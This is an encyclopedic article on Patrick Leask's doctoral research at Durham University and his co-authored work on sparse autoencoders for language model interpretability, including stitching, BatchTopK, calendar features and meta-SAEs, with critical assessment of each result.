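# Patrick Leask: doctoral research at Durham University and work on sparse autoencoders

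## Patrick Leask's career and the method he studies

Patrick Leask is a computer scientist at Durham University who works on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain in understandable terms how a neural network computes its outputs. His best-known work concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into a sum of simpler pieces. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023, and some of them hoped that these pieces would be the model's own basic parts. Leask tested this idea, mostly with Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher, and Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who mentored them both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued that the pieces are not canonical units, which they define as a set of parts that is unique,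 complete and atomic (not divisible further).

### Professional record

As of April 2026, Leask describes himself on his website as a PhD student at Durham, supervised by Noura Al Moubayed, and a fellow of Astra, a programme of the AI safety organisation Constellation. He also reports that he worked in industry as a software engineer for four years, without naming the employer, and took part in MATS 6.0 with Nanda. MATS pairs scholars with mentors in AI safety research, and its sixth round took place in summer 2024. Leask had already started his doctorate by then, since a forum post from July 2024 describes him as a Durham PhD candidate.

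Neither Leask's site nor Durham's pages give a start date or thesis title for his doctorate. The earliest evidence of him at Durham is a September 2023 preprint that lists the university as his affiliation. In August 2026, his page on Durham University's website still listed him as a postgraduate student in the Department of Computer Science, with conference papers but no thesis. He may have finished the degree by then without Durham updating the page.

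Leask also belonged to AI Forensics, an interdisciplinary project funded from 2022 to 2025 by the VolkswagenStiftung, a German research foundation. Its partners were Durham, Cambridge, Kassel, the University of California at Santa Barbara and the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design. Much of the project was social and political critique of AI systems, with contributors from media theory and design as well as computer science, but Leask's part was technical. According to AI Forensics' *Patrick Leask* page, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, he worked in a subproject that aimed to build a benchmark for how far a given model can be interpreted mechanistically. According to its *Latent mechanistic interpretability* page, the researchers planned to train models to perform interpretability tasks on other models. They had encouraging results on small tabular problems and meant to move on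 to images and larger networks. The same page lists a preprint about a video game and then several works on SAEs, but no benchmark, which suggests that the research changed direction around the time Leask joined Nanda's group.

*CoinRun*, the video-game preprint that Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues released in September 2023, addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. Its test, taken from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses the game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training but can be anywhere at test time. An ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A script that only moves right got it in 55.50%, so the agent had mostly learned to go right. The preprint's proposed method,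 ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses images from 50 levels with the coin placement changed, without reward information, to produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. One in effect rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards getting the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. This rose to 71.70% when a human chose the correct candidate and the agent trained further on it. Leask is the fourth of five authors; the first and last, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked at the company Aligned AI. ACE is proprietary, and outsiders cannot reproduce it from the preprint, which does not explain how it generates the candidates. The evidence also comes from a single game, so the subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", somewhat overstates the result.

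### Publications, July 2024 to July 2025

All of Leask's publications in these twelve months concern SAEs or a substitute for them. Several began as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers share early results, and later became papers at the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

Leask shared most of this work. He and Bussmann declared equal contributions on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), which compares large and small autoencoders, and on the ICLR paper, which grew partly out of the post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask is listed first on the workshop version of the stitching work, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*. Bussmann led the work on a training method called BatchTopK, and is first author of both the forum post, *BatchTopK* (Bussmann, 2024), and the later paper, *BatchTopK Sparse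 Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). Leask led *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs*, a short study of how SAEs represent dates. He also led *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which was presented in Vancouver and describes an alternative to SAEs that needs less compute. Durham's profile leaves Nanda off the ITDA paper, but the conference proceedings list him second.

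| Date | Title | Venue | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2024 | Stitching SAEs of different sizes | AI Alignment Forum | Bussmann and Leask (equal contribution) |
| 20 July 2024 | BatchTopK: A Simple Improvement for TopK-SAEs | AI Alignment Forum | Posted by Bussmann |
| 17 August 2024 | Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs | AI Alignment Forum | Leask, Bussmann, Nanda |
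| 24 August 2024 | Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs | AI Alignment Forum | Bussmann, Pearce, Leask, Bloom, Sharkey, Nanda |
| 15 December 2024 | BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders | NeurIPS 2024 workshop | Bussmann, Leask, Nanda |
| 15 December 2024 | Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes | NeurIPS 2024 workshop | Leask, Bussmann, Bloom, Tigges, Al Moubayed, Nanda |
| 25 April 2025 | Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis | ICLR 2025, Singapore | Leask, Bussmann, Pearce, Bloom, Tigges, Al Moubayed, Sharkey, Nanda |
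| 16 July 2025 | Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) | ICML 2025, Vancouver | Leask, Nanda, Al Moubayed |

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes each token, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at each point inside the network. In GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model Leask used for most of these experiments, the activation at the point he studied has 768 numbers. Any information the model has extracted from the text by that stage must be in these activations, and the later layers use them to predict the next token.

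Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot reliably read an activation by assuming that each neuron stands for one thing. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example, from a vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

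One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also adopted in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is an abstract property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". Each feature has its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, rather than its own neuron. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions have to overlap, and they would interfere badly if every feature were present at once. The overlap is tolerable because any given stretch of text has only a few features.

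If superposition is roughly right, the task is to recover the directions, and this is what an SAE attempts. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x of n numbers and turns it into a list f of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of weights and b_enc a list of offsets, both of which the SAE learns in training. The function σ turns negative values into zero, and in some versions small positive ones too, so that most of the m numbers come out as exactly zero. Each of the m positions is a latent, one entry in the SAE's dictionary. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents that are active:

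x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrix W_dec has one column for each latent. That column, a list of n numbers, is the latent's decoder direction. The decoder scales each active latent's direction by how active the latent is, then adds up the results and a fixed offset. In an invented example, it might rebuild the activation for a word on a Korean news site as a large amount of a "Korean" direction plus a smaller amount of a "news" direction.

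Nobody supplies the SAE with a list of concepts. Training adjusts the weights so as to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a great many activations (those from 300 million tokens of web text, for the GPT-2 autoencoders that Leask and colleagues studied). In its basic form the loss is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. S is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the SAE uses its latents more heavily, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than there are numbers in the activation could copy its input almost perfectly and reveal nothing about its structure. Some versions add a third, smaller term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

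Ideally S would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps, and training by gradual adjustment needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Bricken and colleagues therefore used the sum of the latents' activation values. Penalizing this sum pushes down the values of latents that ought to be strongly active, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training can also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking all the activation values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. The lowered values of strongly active latents are harder to fix, and they are a large part of why researchers have kept proposing new kinds of SAE.

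The loss does not reward latents for being meaningful, so it is an empirical finding that they often correspond to something a person can name. Bricken and colleagues supported this finding with detailed studies of individual latents, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the running model, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, so the model was using what the latent tracked. No single neuron behaved the same way. They acknowledged that they had chosen these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the Arabic latent shows what an SAE can find but not what a typical latent is like.

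### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE before training it. This number, m in the equations, is called the dictionary size or width. The two measures of a trained SAE's performance are L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and the reconstruction error, usually reported as mean squared error (MSE).

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 autoencoders ranging from 768 latents to 98,304. The smallest has an L0 of 35.2 and an MSE of 2.72, and the largest has an L0 of 43.9 and an MSE of 1.14. The largest dictionary is 128 times the size of the smallest and has less than half the error, while using only about nine more latents per token. The gains shrink as the dictionary grows, with the first doubling reducing the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. Leask and colleagues also measured how well GPT-2 predicts text when it runs on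 the reconstructed activations. On a scale where 0 is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros and 1 means no damage, the smallest SAE scores 0.915 and the largest 0.980.

These figures are no help in deciding whether two SAEs have learned the same things. For that one can compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so only the angle between them counts. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and an angle of 45 degrees gives about 0.71. Two latents with a score near 1 add almost the same thing to the rebuilt activation, even if they come from different SAEs. They also tend to be active on the same text. Leask and colleagues checked this for two of their smaller SAEs and found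 that, above a cosine of 0.5, similarity in direction closely matched similarity in activity, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is useful because comparing directions takes far less computation than comparing behaviour over a large body of text.

Researchers who compare SAEs of different sizes find feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. The standard example, from Bricken and colleagues, involves base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to respond to all of it. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to the letters in base64 strings, another to the digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text, which they worked out after noticing that it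 responded to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together the three covered roughly what the original latent had covered, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs* contains a tidier example, in which the smallest SAE has one latent for all the days of the week, while the largest has a separate latent for each day and three more that respond to every day.

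Splitting makes it hard to say what an SAE has discovered. If the number of base64 latents depends on a setting the researcher chose, it isn't clear that any of those numbers is a fact about the language model. Bricken and colleagues offered an optimistic answer, conjecturing that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return with an unlimited dictionary. On this view, the model holds groups of similar "true features", and a dictionary too small to list them all combines each group into one latent. Dictionary size would then matter less than it seems to, because even a small SAE would give a fair summary of the model, to which a larger one would add detail.

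Bricken and colleagues had some evidence for their conjecture. They trained SAEs on two language models that differed only in their random starting point, and matched each latent from the first with its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, so the latents were not just accidents of one training run. As they pointed out, this is about the weakest test of universality available, because the two models shared a design and a training set. They also declined to say whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description of it. And in mathematical and scientific text, they saw latents merge as well as split as the dictionary grew, which fits poorly with the idea that larger dictionaries only separate what smaller ones combine. Still, the conjecture gave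 people a reason to train ever larger SAEs, since one with enough latents might provide a complete list of what a model represents.

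## Summer 2024: comparing autoencoders of different sizes

Leask's first publications on SAEs came from the summer 2024 round of MATS. According to MATS, the round had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and included a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California. Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, two of the researchers who joined Leask and Bussmann for the later papers, worked at Decode Research, which develops interpretability tools. A scholar from the same MATS round co-founded Decode Research.

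Leask and Bussmann declared equal contributions on stitching, but the author notes don't otherwise show who ran which experiment. In the BatchTopK paper's acknowledgements, Bussmann and colleagues thank McKenna Fitzgerald for managing the collaboration and AI Safety Support for funding Bussmann and Leask.

### Stitching

Because of feature splitting, it is unclear how much of a larger dictionary is new. Bussmann and Leask reasoned from the loss function that an extra latent can either lower the reconstruction error by representing something the smaller SAE misses, or lower the sparsity penalty by representing a more specific version of something the smaller SAE already has. Their method, stitching, moves latents from one SAE into another to find out which of these a given latent does.

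They used the eight GPT-2 autoencoders described above, each twice the size of the one before. All eight take their activations from the same point, layer 8 of the model's 12, so a decoder direction from one can go into another without conversion.

For each latent in the larger SAE, Bussmann and Leask first computed the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and kept the highest value. One latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responds to the word "with" and has a near-duplicate in the 768-latent SAE, at a similarity of 0.99. Another responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no real counterpart; its closest match, at 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note".

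If the smaller SAE lacks a latent for "make sure", its error should be higher on text that contains the phrase, and it is. The smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE.

Next, Bussmann and Leask inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in error. Inserting latent i adds one term to the reconstruction:

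x̂_new = x̂_small + f_i(x) d_i

Here f_i(x) is how active the latent is in the larger SAE, and d_i is its decoder direction. Latents without a close match almost always lowered the error. Latents with a close match usually raised it, because the smaller SAE was already supplying that direction and now supplied it twice. Bussmann and Leask drew a line at a similarity of 0.7, roughly where most latents switched from helping to hurting. They called those at or below the line novel and those above it reconstruction latents. For the 768-latent and 1,536-latent pair, the results were:

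| Latents in the larger SAE | Number | Lower the error when added | Raise the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity 0.7 or less) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The threshold identifies novel latents more reliably than reconstruction latents. About 96% of the novel latents lowered the error when added, but so did 32% of the reconstruction latents, even though Bussmann and Leask describe these as latents that cannot be added without raising it. In the post's opening summary, novel latents make up about 35% of the larger SAE, but the counts for this pair give 43%. The post doesn't explain the difference.

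Adding all 657 novel latents at once cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to a little under 2.5. The complete 1,536-latent SAE has an error of 2.22, so the novel latents alone closed about half the gap between the two SAEs.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE. To find which ones, Bussmann and Leask linked each latent in the larger SAE to every latent in the smaller one with a similarity above 0.7. This produced connected groups, such as one broad latent tied to two narrow ones. They then replaced a group's latents from the smaller SAE with those from the larger one. A single swap usually raised the error a little but almost always lowered L0, as one would expect if the larger SAE describes the same information with fewer active latents.

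In the ICLR paper, Leask and colleagues added all the novel latents first and then made the swaps. In this order, the swaps also lowered the error on average. After the last swap, the smaller SAE has become the larger one. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings this way, and every stage in between is a working SAE with its own balance of size, error and L0. They combined the two SAEs' fixed offsets with a weighted average, but this hardly matters because the offsets are nearly identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.997).

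The novel latents are evidence that a small SAE does not summarize the model fairly. The 768-latent SAE, for example, has no broad latent that covers "make sure". The workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, warns that researchers may therefore be using SAEs that miss features crucial to the task they are studying. This does not contradict Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, which was about dictionaries of unlimited size. But some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them, and this is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Leask and Bussmann followed this up with meta-SAEs.

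#### How far the result generalises

The stitching post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked for a comparison of SAEs of the same size but with different random seeds. Such a comparison would help show whether some of the novel latents were due to chance in training rather than to dictionary size. Leask and colleagues later made one between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, in which 94% of latents counted as reconstruction latents and only 6% as novel.

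In experiments by the research group EleutherAI, SAEs trained with different seeds shared only about 53% of their features, and wider SAEs shared fewer than narrow ones. EleutherAI suggested that the overlap may depend on the SAE's design, and the two groups may also have matched latents differently. The 94% figure is good evidence that dictionary size explains most of the novel latents in Leask's own SAEs, but I would not assume the same of other SAEs.

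The method also worked on other models. Bussmann and Leask reported similar results for two SAEs trained on Pythia-410M, a small open model. For the ICLR paper, Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They could again turn the smaller SAE into the larger one step by step, but the cosine similarity threshold separating novel from redundant latents fell from 0.7 to 0.4. A researcher who kept the old threshold would have labelled many redundant latents as novel. Cosine similarity is therefore a useful shortcut only after someone has run the insertion test on the SAEs in question and found the threshold.

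### Frankenstein SAEs

If many latents in larger SAEs represent things that smaller SAEs already cover, each latent should contribute more in a dictionary made only of novel ones. Bussmann and Leask tried this in the forum post and called the results "Frankenstein" SAEs. They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. Then they retrained the decoder directions on 100 million tokens. Without retraining, performance began to degrade as they drew on more SAEs, because latents with similarities just under 0.7 still overlap, and the overlaps add up.

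A Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 latents had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But Frankenstein SAEs also activate far more latents at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, against about 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. Any SAE can reduce its error by activating more latents, so a fair test would need an ordinary SAE trained with a weaker sparsity penalty to match the Frankenstein SAE's L0. The post doesn't include one. The method doesn't reduce the amount of training either, since the 40,214 latents come from seven SAEs with 97,536 latents in total.

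One of the researchers behind OpenAI's TopK autoencoders (described in the next part) said that error and L0 should always be judged together, because a run that improves one and worsens the other is easy to misread. Bussmann and Leask conceded that stitching was not necessarily a great way to improve the trade-off, but argued that a low L0 matters mainly as a proxy for interpretable latents, and that stitching leaves the latents as interpretable as before. This is fair for single latents, since each one still responds to exactly the same text. It is less convincing for a whole activation, because a reader would have to interpret about 110 latents instead of 44. The ICLR paper does not include Frankenstein SAEs.

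### BatchTopK

BatchTopK, a method for training SAEs, has probably had more everyday use than anything else from that summer. The GPT-2 autoencoders in the stitching work used the basic sparsity penalty. TopK, which OpenAI researchers had applied to language models earlier in 2024, avoids the penalty's side effects by removing it. For each token, a TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is exactly k. But every token then gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent.

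Bussmann and colleagues relaxed this rule by ranking activation values across a whole batch, the set of inputs that the SAE processes in one training step. With n inputs in the batch, the SAE keeps the n × k largest values, regardless of which inputs they come from. For example, suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with latent values of 9, 7, 5 and 1 on the first and 4, 2, 1 and 0 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first input and 4 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, 9, 7, 5 and 4, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. If the decoder directions had length one and were at right angles to each other, the discarded values would contribute 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 to the squared error under TopK, but only 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 under BatchTopK.

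In the experiments, each batch held 4,096 tokens. Some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few were the marker that opens each sequence, which has no text before it.

Ranking across a batch is awkward after training, because whether a latent is active on one input then depends on which other inputs happen to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold:

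θ = average over batches of the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps

In the invented batch, the smallest value kept is 4. After training, a latent is active whenever its value is above θ, regardless of the other inputs. The trained SAE is therefore a simple case of JumpReLU, an existing design in which each latent learns its own threshold.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the three designs after training on a billion tokens. On GPT-2 Small, with k set to 32, BatchTopK mostly had a lower reconstruction error than TopK across dictionaries from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and it damaged the model's predictions less. With 12,288 latents, it also beat both TopK and JumpReLU at k = 16, 32 and 64. The results on Gemma 2 2B were more mixed. BatchTopK again beat TopK, and it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU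 only at k = 16. The damage to predictions is arguably the more important measure, since it reflects whether the SAE has kept what the model uses.

BatchTopK's clearer advantage over JumpReLU is convenience. A researcher who wants an average of 32 active latents can set that number directly, whereas with JumpReLU they have to train several SAEs with different penalties and see which comes closest. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people can interpret BatchTopK latents, but they expected these to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

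#### The "activation lottery"

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, objected that ranking across a batch creates an "activation lottery", in which latents that are rarely active but reach very high values are selected over latents that are often active at moderate values, even if the latter are more informative. Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, scores every latent over the batch, for instance by the overall size of its values, then applies BatchTopK only to a pool of the highest-scoring latents. When the pool includes every latent, the method is the same as BatchTopK.

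Oozeer and colleagues tested Sampled-SAE on Pythia-160M. With small pools, the latents were better at picking out specified concepts, such as a text's sentiment. The SAEs also showed less absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to respond in cases that a more specific latent covers. BatchTopK still gave the best combination of low error and latents that a language model could explain. There is a trade-off, but the evidence that a lottery causes it is weak. Oozeer and colleagues built an artificial dataset with known features, some rare and strong and others common and weak, which could have tested the explanation directly. On it, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but Sampled-SAE trained so poorly that they postponed the comparison. They also trained on only 25 million tokens, a fortieth of what Bussmann and colleagues used.

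People have kept using BatchTopK despite the criticism. Bussmann used it in his experiments with Matryoshka SAEs, a later design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. In July 2026, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used it for every SAE, with a fixed threshold after training.

### Calendar features

Another commenter on the stitching post asked whether the new latents formed when a latent splits are separate alternatives or can blend, as red, green and blue do in a colour. The commenter suggested testing this with the days of the week, which Bussmann and Leask were already studying. Their work led to the August 2024 post *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, which compares the decoder directions of latents for weekdays, months and years across the same GPT-2 autoencoders.

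They mainly used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the latents in two dimensions. In the weekday plot, the smallest SAE's single weekday latent lay near the average of all the weekday latents, and the latents for each day clustered together, whichever SAE they came from. SAEs of different sizes had therefore found much the same directions for the individual days. Months also split from one latent into many. This looks more like a set of alternatives than a blend, but the post compares only directions and doesn't measure how often the latents are active together, which the commenter had asked about.

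The results for years were messier. Only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years, and most year latents responded to a range of years or to a pattern such as the start and end of decades. Leask and his co-authors plotted all of these latents together and found that they ran anticlockwise in order of date. The angle seemed to reflect a latent's date, and the distance from the centre how specific it was about time.

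They then placed latents that weren't directly about years on the same plot, and many of these also fell in historical order. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order was imperfect, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date and "knight" much earlier. The labelled examples were a random selection from the latents that a person could assign a date to, so they don't show how well the ordering holds across the whole dictionary.

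This timeline did not correspond to any single latent, nor to a principal component of the full set of decoder directions. If the timeline captures how GPT-2 represents historical period, that representation would be missing from a list of the SAE's latents, and a researcher could find it only by studying how the latents relate to one another. Leask and his co-authors tried to automate the search by using a clustering algorithm to group similar decoder directions. The algorithm recovered the single-year latents but missed the weekdays and months, and most of the clusters it found had no structure they could interpret.

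## August 2024 to April 2025: the case against canonical units

Some latents in the stitching experiments resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once. Feature splitting can't explain these, because a latent that splits off from a broader one should resemble only that one. Bussmann, Leask and Michael Pearce, another independent researcher, suspected that these latents were compounds of simpler parts. As joint first authors, they tested the idea with meta-SAEs in an August 2024 forum post. Nanda mentored the work with Lee Sharkey of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The results became the second half of the ICLR paper's argument.

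Leask and colleagues require canonical units to be unique, complete and atomic, and stitching had shown that smaller SAEs are incomplete. If the latents of larger SAEs are compounds, then enlarging the dictionary makes an SAE more complete but its latents less atomic, so no size yields canonical units. This argument applies only to SAEs, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

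### Why sparsity favours compounds

Suppose a model has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but training favours the second because it is sparser, even though a "blue square" latent adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

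The GPT-2 autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the sum of activation values rather than the number of active latents, but the incentive is the same. Say that the directions for blue (b) and square (s) have length one and are at right angles, and that the activation is b + s. The sums are then:

two separate latents: 1 + 1 = 2

one compound latent: ‖b + s‖ = √2 ≈ 1.41

The compound latent cuts the penalty by 29% without reducing accuracy. But compounds take up more of the dictionary, since covering ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 separate latents or 100 compound ones. Compounds should therefore become more common as dictionaries grow, and other researchers had already seen wide SAEs learn them in toy models.

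In real text the incentive is probably stronger, because properties occur together. Every time a model reads about Einstein, it probably also represents physics and Germany. The sparsest solution is a single Einstein latent that adds all of these to the rebuilt activation.

### Meta-SAEs

To look for compounds, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each decoder direction d_i as a sum of a few directions from its own dictionary:

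d_i ≈ a_i1 m_1 + a_i2 m_2 + … + b

Here m_j is the direction of meta-latent j, a_ij is its activation on latent i (usually zero), and b is a fixed offset. The meta-SAE takes no text or language model activations as input.

Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using each latent as one training example. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of four active per latent. There are about 21 latents for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE can't give each direction its own meta-latent and has to learn directions that many latents share. On average, each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents.

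The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into six meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy and the cosmos | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

A rugby latent similarly breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. But the researchers admitted to cherry-picking some examples in the forum post, and the most common meta-latent, active on 2% of latents, had no obvious meaning.

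For a broader test, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation of each latent from text that activated it, and of each meta-latent from the latents it was active on. They then gave the model the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents clearly carry information about the latents, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough, and the correct latent had contributed to the explanations of its meta-latents.

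The forum post also describes a study of feature splitting using a meta-SAE trained on all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. The SAE with 24,576 latents has a latent for the word "talk", with a single active meta-latent for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, this latent splits into several, all of which keep that meta-latent and most of which add others. The latent for "talk" as a noun adds one for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for phrases such as "let's talk about" adds one for "let's" and "I want to". Latents in smaller SAEs also had fewer active meta-latents on average, as the argument predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions from smaller SAEs tend to recur in the larger ones. They therefore appeared more often in the meta-SAE's training data, which favored giving each its own meta-latent.

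Many meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became slightly worse. Many latents in a large SAE are therefore roughly combinations of latents that a small SAE already has.

### Editing facts about Tokyo

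If meta-latents are real parts of a latent, changing one of them should change one part of what the model does. The forum post describes a test of this on the country, continent, language and currency that GPT-2 Small associates with Tokyo. Replacing the SAE's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent changed all four at once, and the model then favoured France, Europe, French and the euro.

With meta-latents, the researchers could change some attributes and keep others. They removed three meta-latents from the Tokyo latent (city references, names starting with T, and Japan) and added one from Paris for features of Romance languages. GPT-2 then gave French and the euro a higher probability than Japanese and the yen, but still placed Tokyo in Japan and in Asia. However, "Japan" fell from over 300 times as likely as "France" to less than three times as likely.

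The evidence is thin. The experiments covered three cities, and the successful edits in the post all turn Tokyo into Paris. The researchers found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, so some may have worked by luck. They did not check what else the edits did to the model. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for words containing "us", which the researchers found hard to explain. The ICLR paper leaves the experiment out.

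### How strong the argument is

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions leave out almost half of the variation between latents. The missing part of the Einstein latent might be unique to Einstein, or it might break down further.

A decomposition like this may also not reveal parts at all, because related concepts tend to have similar directions even when neither is part of the other. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, the Einstein latent has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with a latent for Edison, but Edison is not a component of Einstein. A commenter on the forum post objected that a lossy meta-SAE might be trainable even on an ideal SAE, if the data had rare properties that the meta-SAE could ignore with little added error. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so there would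 be nothing for a meta-SAE to find, but wasn't sure that such an SAE was possible or even desirable. Much therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to require latents to be "atomic". If concepts are related in a web, with none more basic than the rest, no method could meet that requirement.

The researchers thought their meta-latents might be no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size, and pointed out that a meta-SAE as large as the original would learn the same latents again. Their argument that SAE latents are not atomic still holds, because showing that a latent has structure does not require identifying its smallest parts. But "Einstein is made of science, fame and Germany" is only one of several possible descriptions.

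The paper also covers only two language models and no very large SAEs, and its meta-SAE results come from a single GPT-2 dictionary. Its conclusion that no SAE size would work is an extrapolation, although the argument about sparsity gives some reason to expect it to hold.

Leask and colleagues still considered SAEs useful, and advised researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that best suits their task. They supported this with two sets of tests on the GPT-2 autoencoders. The first measured how well a single latent could predict a known property of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive. Across eight datasets, no size was consistently best. The second tested whether removing the latents for one concept would damage a classifier for that concept without affecting other classifiers. Scores on this test generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not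 steadily. The advice is sensible, but researchers must still find the right size by trial and error.

### Whether two SAEs of the same size agree

The paper discusses uniqueness less than the other two properties. SAEs of different sizes clearly learn different dictionaries. For SAEs of the same size, the evidence conflicts. Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents, but EleutherAI matched only 53% between two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Much of the gap may come from how the two groups counted matches.

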